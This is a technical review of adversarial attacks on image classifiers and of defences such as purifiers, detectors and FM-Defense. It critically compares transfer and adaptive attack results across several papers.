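At the smaller budget, BFA's average success rate on the victims falls from 51.4% to 6.9%, and OPS's from 71.9% to 14.3%. The attacks still fool the surrogate nearly every time, so the drop comes from poorer transfer to the victims.

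This doesn't show that the errors at 16/255 came from spoiled images. A perturbation that exploits a weakness common to all the networks would also lose most of its effect at a quarter of the size. In a linear classifier, it would shift the score by only a quarter as much, which could leave most images correctly classified.

Other results suggest that the direction of the change matters more than its size. PGD and BFA can both change each pixel by up to 16/255, but PGD fools the victims only 6.2% of the time. In the benchmark, FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full 16/255, so no attack within the limit makes a larger change. Yet FGSM fools ViT on 11.9% of images, while BFA fools it on 52.7%.

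Targeted attacks are even stronger evidence, because a spoiled picture might make several networks fail but wouldn't make them agree on one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance from 1,000. L2T, which learns which image transformations to use at each step, produces the chosen label at 16/255 on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT. The targeted rates in *Shared Vulnerabilities* are far lower, at 11.7% for OPS and 0.6% for BFA, but the paper lists only ten steps for its attacks on classifiers, while the benchmark allows 300 for targeted attacks.

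Targeted tests also largely avoid counting clean errors as successful attacks, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes seldom land on the attacker's chosen label. Under the L2T attack, adversarial training and randomised smoothing give that label on at most 0.2% of images, and NRP and DiffPure on less than 3%. HGD gives it on 86.8%, about as often as an undefended network. The OPS attack is an exception, with a listed targeted success rate of 45.2% against adversarial training but only 19.7% against undefended VGG-16, so its figures for the defences may include every wrong answer.

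Whether a perturbation budget of 16/255 is too large depends on the purpose of the test. A budget of 4/255 is better for studying why networks share weaknesses, because it leaves less room for other explanations. A defender mainly wants to know whether the system will give wrong answers, and real attackers don't have to stop at 4/255. If a person can still recognise the dog in a picture, a classifier that calls it a truck has made an error, whatever the cause.

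Differences between defences are also easier to detect at the larger budget. At 4/255, BFA succeeds against ViT-B on 2.0% of images, or ten out of 500. A defence that halved this rate would save five images, too few to distinguish from chance. A defender would learn most by testing at several budgets and comparing the attack at each one with random noise of the same size, to show how much of the damage is due to size alone.

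Using only photographs that every network gets right may understate how often attacks succeed on a typical photograph, because these photographs are probably easier, with more distance to the nearest wrong class. Keeping every photograph that the attacked network gets right would exclude errors that the attack did not cause, without introducing this bias.

The two papers report considerably different results even with the same surrogate architecture and budget. OPS fools ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark but ViT-B on only 65.0% in the July tests. Clean errors explain very little of this gap, since ViT's clean error rate is unlikely to exceed its 7.5% error rate under I-FGSM. Easier photographs or different versions of the networks may account for the rest. Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights are more robust because they were trained with stronger image augmentation. Scores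 from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing defences.

### Choosing the surrogate

BFA makes the adversarially trained network misclassify only about a tenth of the images it otherwise gets right. The network may be hard to fool, or an ordinary ResNet-50 may be a poor surrogate for it. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests these explanations with an ordinary and an adversarially trained ("robust") ResNet-50, which differ only in their training. It crafts attacks on each network and tests them on the other. The table gives success rates at 4/255.

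| Attack | Ordinary to robust | Robust to ordinary | Robust network attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4 | 5.6 | 32.2 |
| BFA | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| OPS | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.4 |

Both explanations are partly right. The robust network resists even an attacker with full access about two thirds of the time. But PGD succeeds 80 times as often when computed on the robust network as on the ordinary one. BFA and OPS are weaker than PGD in a direct attack, so their ability to transfer from an ordinary network doesn't help here.

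Similar training matters most for transfer to a robust network, so robust surrogates work better than an ordinary one even when their architectures are quite different from the target's. PGD attacks from a robust ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B fooled the robust ResNet-50 7.1% of the time on average at 4/255, and 37.6% at 16/255. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 0.4% of the time at 4/255.

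Robust surrogates also work well against ordinary victims. At 16/255, PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B on 8.8% of images and ViT-B on 3.0%. The same simple attack from a robust Swin-B fooled them on 68.0% and 71.4%. The paper treats this as further evidence that the large budget overstates transfer. An equally good explanation is that robust networks rely on features that most other networks also use, so their gradients point the attacker towards those features.

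DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images in each class. It has the highest success rate of any attack in the benchmark against both adversarial training (70.8%) and randomised smoothing (85.7%), the two defences that BFA hardly affected. Withstanding BFA therefore does not guarantee that these defences will withstand an attacker with a better surrogate.

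A surrogate can be an autoencoder instead of a classifier. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker with at most 20 unlabelled images and no pretrained network. The attacker rotates the images or shuffles their pieces, adds a small adversarial perturbation and trains an autoencoder to restore the originals. A second loss term pulls the autoencoder's features for clean and perturbed images together. To attack a new image, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most degrades its restoration.

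With a budget of about 25/255, the attack reduced the average accuracy of seven ordinary convolutional networks to 24.8%, compared with 43.7% for the earlier method it improves on. A little robustness in the surrogate helped here as well. Surrogates trained against perturbations of 2/255 produced better attacks than those trained against 8/255, which left the victims 35.9% accurate. Malik and colleagues, who include the lead author of the NRP paper, also tested the attack on networks protected by NRP. It consistently beat the earlier method, but they present those results only as graphs. The method is now of historical interest, but it showed that withholding labels and training data doesn't rule out a transfer attack.

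### Features designed by hand

All these defences use features that a network has learned. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether features designed by hand are different enough to stop a perturbation from carrying over. They used the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a greyscale image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of a few directions. This summary is coarse, so it might be expected to discard faint noise.

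Hsain and colleagues computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, then passed the attacked images to classifiers that see only the HOG features. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, an ordinary neural network, lost 14.4%. They conclude that hand-engineered features give no protection.

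The reported accuracies appear to come from the images the classifiers were trained on, which makes the evidence weaker than it seems. Cross-validation, which tests on images held back from training, gave much lower accuracy for most of the classifiers. The table shows accuracies in per cent for the standard HOG settings at 4/255.

| Classifier | Training images, clean | Training images, FGSM | Held-back images, clean |
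|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 | 30.4 | 26.9 |
| Decision tree | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0 | 27.4 | 41.3 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3 | 31.0 | 33.4 |

The kernel support vector machine seems to lose more than half its accuracy under attack. But it does almost as badly on clean images it wasn't trained on, so the attack may mostly have stopped it from recognising images it had memorised. Nearest neighbours is more accurate on attacked training images than on new clean ones.

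Only the linear support vector machine performs about equally well on old and new images, so the drop in its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4% is the best evidence that the perturbation survives HOG. Averaging the edge strengths over larger blocks reduced the relative loss from 35% to 27%.

The size of the perturbations is also in some doubt. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between clean and attacked images for perturbations of 8/255, but a change that small would leave the similarity above 0.99 for an image of medium brightness. Either they calculated the similarity on something other than the pixels, or the perturbations were larger than stated.

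FGSM did more damage than PGD in every test on HOG features. Hsain and colleagues present this as a reversal of the usual order, but AlexNet's accuracy was also lower under FGSM (about 77%) than under PGD (about 83%), and single-step attacks often transfer better than plain iterative ones. The study tests no attacks designed to transfer, such as feature-level attacks. It supports the modest conclusion that a hand-designed feature doesn't automatically block a perturbation, even one made without that feature in mind.

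### The missing test of FM-Defense

There appears to be no published test of FM-Defense against FIA, P2FA, BFA, OPS or any other attack designed to transfer. The benchmark includes no detectors, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* leaves them out because it considers a detector just another binary classifier. The closest substitute is the test of FeatureLens on DAmageNet, but FeatureLens never varies a feature, so the result is weak evidence about FM-Defense.

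The defence's scores against FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack also cannot replace the missing test, because a defence can work very well against simple attacks and give almost no protection against stronger ones. DiffPure, for example, is 91.3% accurate against I-FGSM but 11.1% accurate against OPS, with the same surrogate, images and budget.

Testing a detector takes extra care because many transferred images don't fool the protected classifier. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images that FM-Defense handles correctly when clean, and the attack fools the protected classifier on 300 of them.

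| | Fooled the classifier | Did not fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 300 | 700 |
| Passed by the detector | 90 | 10 |
| Flagged, then given the right label | 150 | 650 |
| Flagged, then given a wrong label | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged, then rejected | 20 | 0 |

The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacked images (90%), but only 210 of the 300 that fooled the classifier (70%). The complete defence mislabels 170 images: the 90 misclassified images that the detector missed and 80 that the purifier got wrong. The classifier had labelled half of those 80 correctly before the purifier redrew them. The defence reduces the error rate from 30% to 17%, or to 19% if rejected images count as errors.

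The tester also needs to know how many of these images the detector flags when they are clean. On digits, FM-Defense flagged 87% of clean images at its strictest reported threshold, so flagging 90% of attacked ones would be almost no evidence that it detects the attack. It would help to record how often the attack fools the network that guesses the class for the purifier. It would also help to run the whole test with I-FGSM and then with BFA or OPS, at both 4/255 and 16/255.

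## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence or one like it

A defence may stop transfer attacks only because the attacker has never seen it. An attacker who has read about the defence can run the whole system and search for images it gets wrong. An attacker who lacks the defender's trained networks can still train similar ones or download a public defence of the same kind.

### Putting the defence inside the attack

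Let $g_\omega$ be the processing that the defence applies to an image, where $\omega$ stands for its random choices, such as the noise that DiffPure adds. An oblivious attacker maximises the classifier's loss $L(f(x'),y)$. An adaptive attacker maximises the loss of the whole system:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[L(f(g_\omega(x')),y)\right].$$

This is expectation over transformation again, except that the random changes now come from the defence. The attacker averages the gradient over a few runs of the defence at each step, because a perturbation computed on a single run may depend on noise that will be different the next time.

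The attack also needs a gradient for every step of the defence, and some steps have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers. Both 7.4 and 7.45 become 7, so the gradient is zero, even though raising the value to 7.6 would change the output to 8. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem by running the real defence to calculate the loss, but using a smooth stand-in to calculate the gradient. The simplest stand-in returns the image unchanged, which works well if the defence makes only small changes.

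Sometimes a gradient exists but gives the attacker no useful direction, which is called gradient masking. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, found a clear case while testing image compression as a defence for a ResNet-50. When PGD at 4/255 used the gradients of a learned codec called Hyperprior, accuracy stayed at 78.8%, the same as on clean images. When they trained a small network to imitate the codec and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Replacing the codec's gradients with random noise made PGD no weaker, so those gradients carried no useful information.

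An attacker who ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 48.8%, while one with full access didn't reduce it at all. More knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have failed for technical reasons. Repeating a defence can also make attacks fail this way. Against 50 rounds of JPEG compression, PGD at 8/255 left accuracy at 67.9% when the gradients passed through all 50 rounds, but reduced it to 7.1% when they passed through only one.

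For a detector based on morphs, the attacker has to make the false label stable. Let $t$ be the false label, $p_t$ the probability that the classifier gives it, and $m_{i,\Delta}(x')$ the morph made by changing code $i$ by $\Delta$. The resistance is a count, which has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with an average probability:

$$\tilde r_i(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[p_t(m_{i,\Delta}(x'))\big], \qquad \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\; -\log p_t(x') + \lambda\sum_i \max\big(0,\;\theta_i-\tilde r_i(x')\big).$$

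The first term of the objective gives the image its false label. The second raises the resistance for each code up to the threshold $\theta_i$. With a threshold of 30%, the attacker needs the false label on only 30 of every 100 morphs. The substitute for the real count is imperfect, because a label can have a probability of 30% on every morph and never be the most likely one. The attacker would therefore have to set a higher target or check the real count.

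An attacker can target a purifier with the first objective in this section, using the purifier as $g_\omega$. FM-Defense combines a detector and a purifier, so the attacker can either get the image past the detector with its false label or make it fail narrowly enough that the purifier repairs it into the wrong class. For the second option, the attacker can focus on the network that guesses the class.

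The attack may be harder on digits than on faces, because the digit decoder works from only 20 codes and the attacker may have to make it produce an image that really looks like a 3. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on FM-Defense, so the best guide is how similar defences fared.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could fool it every time. They therefore trained several autoencoders and chose one at random at run time, comparing the random choice to a cipher's key. Accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0% to 80%.

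Later that year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner defeated the randomised version without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for a single image that would beat all of them, minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(f(R_j(x'))\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

Here $R_j$ is a copy of the reformer, and $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to the reformed image. $D_j$ is the suspicion score from a copy of the detector, and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The attacker set the copied detectors to flag 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the real detectors too.

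They then sent the images to a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders. The attack produced the chosen label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet made the attack somewhat harder, since the perturbations had to be larger than for an undefended classifier, with an average Euclidean length of 2.25 instead of 1.64 on MNIST and 0.45 instead of 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled APE-GAN every time, by attacking the purifier and classifier together. On average, the purified images were further from the originals (a distance of 5.8) than the attacked images were (4.3). Purification strengthened faint lines in the attacked images. A purifier is also a neural network, and an attacker can make it amplify a perturbation that it should remove.

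*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet is vulnerable even to oblivious attackers, who don't know about the defence, when they use attacks based on the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. MagNet's earlier success against oblivious attackers therefore depended partly on which attacks Meng and Chen had chosen.

In 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini ran PGD through HGD's denoiser and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%. The denoiser is an ordinary network, so the attack needed no special technique.

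Defense-GAN held up better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fooled it on 45% of MNIST digits that year, using BPDA to get past its long search for codes. They also found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect search would have returned these unchanged, so removing everything the generator can't produce would not have made the classifier safe. The actual search is imperfect and altered the images, so the attackers also needed BPDA.

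Defences have often failed even after their creators tried adaptive attacks on them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted such evaluations. In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues examined defences that adjust the image or the network at test time, including SOAP. None significantly improved on a fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying classifier. SOAP lost nearly all of its advantage under attacks that, unlike Shi and colleagues' own adaptive test, accounted for its purification steps.

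This record is a reason to be cautious about averaging shifted copies inside the network. The method kept most of its gain against an attacker who knew every shift, but Lao and colleagues ran that test themselves.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr proved in 2022 that detection is nearly as hard as classification, at least if computing time is unlimited, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a detector and classifier together withstand any change up to a distance $\epsilon$, meaning that they accept a clean image $x$ and either flag or correctly label every image within $\epsilon$ of it.

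Given an attacked image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the defender can search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is in range. Any accepted image it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label is correct. Returning that label gives the defender a classifier that withstands changes of $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting anything.

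Such a search would usually take far too long, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier or rule out a good detector, but it can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

FM-Defense's detector flagged no clean faces and caught every FGSM attack at a budget of 0.3. If it did as well against all attacks of that size, that would also imply a classifier that withstands changes of 0.15, or about 38/255, on roughly 95% of faces. The best of eleven adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested was 25.1% accurate against PGD at 16/255. Identifying faces is a different task, but the gap is very large.

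Wang and colleagues claim success only against oblivious attackers, so the proof doesn't contradict them. The proof also applies only to clean images that the detector accepts. At the strictest threshold reported on MNIST, the detector accepts 13% of clean digits, and the classifier implied by the proof would be unremarkable.

### Attacking one purifier through another

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests an attacker who has a public purifier of the same general kind as the defender's. Its attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a surrogate purifier and a classifier, averaging the gradient over five runs. The surrogate is DDIM, a diffusion purifier that runs the noising process to 15% of its full length, then removes the noise in three large steps. With so few denoising steps, the attacker can compute exact gradients without running out of memory. The attack takes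 40 PGD steps and 2.3 minutes per image.

The table gives the share of 500 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies after each purifier has processed them, at an attack budget of 4/255. MimicDiffusion, ContrastDiff, DCDefense and SSNI are diffusion purifiers, like DiffPure.

| Purifier | Clean images | PGD ignoring the purifier | PGDTransfer through DDIM | PGDTransfer through the mean filter |
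|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 51.4 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

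The paper's headline average for DDIM, 80.4%, includes the network without a purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%. Errors on clean images average only 7.3%, so they explain little of that figure. At 8/255 every purifier failed on at least 97% of images, and at 16/255 every purifier failed on every image.

In a targeted test with perturbations of up to 16/255, PGDTransfer produced the attacker's chosen label on 62% to 97% of images, depending on the purifier, while PGD that ignored the purifier did so on at most 5.8%. Damage to the images therefore can't explain the results either.

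How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate. Attacks through the mean filter defeat other simple filters but barely affect DiffPure. The paper's explanation is that a weak purifier lets through many perturbations, most of which a stronger one removes. Attacks through DDIM have to survive a strong purifier, so they tend to survive weaker ones too.

Averaging over five runs per step also helps the attack. With only one run, its success rate against DiffPure fell from 63.6% to 49.0%. BPDA with the unchanged image as a stand-in for the purified one reached only 15.8%, because diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much for that approximation.

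The attacker had a large advantage because the surrogate and the victim used the same ResNet-50, so the perturbation had to transfer only between purifiers. The paper correctly argues from the mean filter results that sharing a classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, but those results don't show how well the attack would work without a shared classifier. Between different ordinary classifiers, PGD succeeded only 2.8% of the time at the same budget. The 80.4% therefore applies to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier, which is realistic when the defender uses a public classifier. Four of the five diffusion purifiers also add noise up to the same point as DDIM, although the filters and JPEG, which work quite differently, were mostly even easier to fool.

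### Sensitivity maps

To explain why one attack works against so many purifiers, *Shared Vulnerabilities* introduces adversarial sensitivity maps. For each purifier, the procedure adds five patterns of random noise to an image, with every value moved up or down by 16/255, and measures how the output changes. Each colour value at each position then gets one of three labels:

- 0 if the output hardly changes under any pattern, so the purifier has removed the noise
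- −1 if the output always shifts in the same direction, even though the noise went both ways
- +1 if the output still depends on the noise, so an attacker may be able to use that position

The similarity of two purifiers is the cosine of the angle between their maps, averaged over 100 photographs. Every pair had positive similarity, which *Shared Vulnerabilities* interprets as evidence that the purifiers leave the same parts of an image exposed.

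Positive values alone are weak evidence for this. Suppose two purifiers each label 70% of positions +1, 20% −1 and 10% 0, but choose those positions independently. Their expected similarity is

$$\frac{(0.7-0.2)^2}{0.9}\approx 0.28,$$

although their sensitive positions coincide only by chance. A fair comparison would shuffle the positions in one map and check how far the similarity drops. The map also doesn't show which way an attacker should change a sensitive value, so the transfer results are much better evidence of a shared weakness than the maps are.

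The method works better for classifiers. Each pixel in a classifier's map is marked +1 if raising its value would raise the loss, −1 if raising it would lower the loss, and 0 if the gradient is close to zero. Positive and negative gradients should be about equally common, so unrelated maps would have a similarity near zero. Ordinary classifiers scored near zero, while adversarially trained ones had consistently positive similarity with one another.

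### Robust classifiers and vision-language models

Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers was much weaker than between purifiers. At 4/255, PGD computed on one of four such networks fooled the other three on 5.8% of images on average, and OPS did almost the same, at 5.9%. Direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42%. At 16/255, the transfer averages rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS. Most adversarial images made on one network at the smaller budget therefore failed on the others, though robust training may still make networks more alike, as the paper argues.

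The researchers also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They kept its language model fixed and swapped the encoder that turns the picture into features, using ordinary CLIP and three encoders made more robust by adversarial training (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP). At 4/255, attacks computed with CLIP changed at most 0.6% of correct answers when the model used a robust encoder. Attacks computed with one robust encoder changed 8.2% of correct answers on average when the model used a different robust encoder.

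Direct attacks on the robust encoders also had low success rates, between 13% and 14%. An attack computed with FARE succeeded against SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, almost as often as one computed with SimCLIP itself (12.8%). Both encoders are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which may account for some of this similarity.

The experiments leave out detectors, so they don't show whether an attack that evades one morph-based detector would evade another. They also leave out purifiers based on small autoencoders or GANs, the kinds most similar to FM-Defense. The compression study fills part of this gap, because its learned codecs are autoencoders.

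### Realistic reconstructions

Räber and colleagues found that a codec is harder to attack if it returns realistic pictures. They call a codec realistic if its reconstructions as a group look like natural images, even if individual details are invented. Such a codec might discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate another plausible one. CRDR, one of the codecs they tested, has a setting for realism, so they could vary it within a single model. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior.

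The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind each codec, in per cent, with a budget of 4/255 for the attacks.

| Codec | Clean images | Attacker ignores the codec | Codec's own gradients | BPDA, unchanged image | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
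| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

A defence should be judged by its lowest score. By that standard, high-realism CRDR does best in the table, and HiFiC (11.8%) beats Hyperprior (1.0%). An attack that computed gradients at a different realism setting lowered CRDR's score only slightly further, to 34.5%.

On a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400 reduced accuracy from 36.1% to 19.2% with high realism and from 16.2% to 7.7% with low realism. With high realism, doubling the steps from 200 to 400 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so this form of attack had nearly reached its limit.

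The realistic setting's advantage comes partly from better accuracy on clean images. But it also kept 31% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 17% for the less realistic setting, so realism does seem to help. The codec greatly lowers clean accuracy, though, which is about 81% for the same classifier without it. Putting CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers also lowered the accuracy of all eleven under PGD, by four to six points at 4/255. A defender who already has a robust classifier would therefore do better without the codec.

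Räber and colleagues hoped that diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, might be even harder to attack. Their imitation network failed completely against a diffusion purifier at 8/255. PGD with averaging reduced accuracy to about 28% on 64 images that the system had classified correctly, but one GPU could attack only 16 images a day.

PGDTransfer has since made such attacks easy to run. At 8/255 it fooled the classifier behind each of the five diffusion purifiers at least 97% of the time. Realistic output may still offer some protection at 4/255, where these purifiers failed on 73% of images on average, compared with 91% for the two filters and JPEG. But SSNI, a diffusion purifier, also failed on 91%, so realistic output doesn't guarantee protection. Nobody has yet reported PGDTransfer results for CRDR.

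### Drawing an autoencoder at random

To protect FM-Defense from an attacker who knows its design, training data and training procedure, Wang and colleagues suggest training a large and varied pool of autoencoders and drawing one at random for each device, session or even image. They argue that randomness of the kind used in cryptography could "guarantee the computational difficulty for the attacker".

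This is essentially MagNet's proposal, which Carlini and Wagner had defeated more than two years before FM-Defense appeared. The FM-Defense paper doesn't cite that attack. The comparison with cryptography fails because knowing one key of a good cipher reveals nothing about another, whereas autoencoders that learn the same task from the same images tend to have similar weaknesses. That is why Carlini and Wagner could beat 16 autoencoders they had never seen using 32 they had trained themselves.

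Making the pool larger doesn't solve this, because a perturbation that fools 60% of the autoencoders succeeds on 60% of random draws, whether the pool holds ten or ten thousand. Drawing a new autoencoder for every image can even help an attacker who is able to retry. With three independent draws, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.4^3$, or about 94%.

PGDTransfer makes the proposal look even weaker, because a single diffusion surrogate was enough to fool purifiers that work in completely different ways. The surrogate and the purifiers shared a classifier, but this is less of an objection here because Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the classifier. Their detector might still help, since an image would have to keep its false label across the morphs an unknown autoencoder produces, and neither MagNet nor PGDTransfer tests that.

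Building the pool would also take a lot of work, because someone would have to inspect the codes of every autoencoder in it. With 1,000 autoencoders of 20 codes each, that would mean checking 20,000 codes. If only the autoencoders varied, every purifier would rely on the same network to guess the class, so an attacker who fooled that network could mislead all of them.

A defender could test whether the pool is varied enough by optimising an attack against half the autoencoders and trying it on the other half. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. They write that without stronger justification or proof, "it is not appropriate to dismiss the possibility" that FM-Defense did well because the attacks were "not strong enough".
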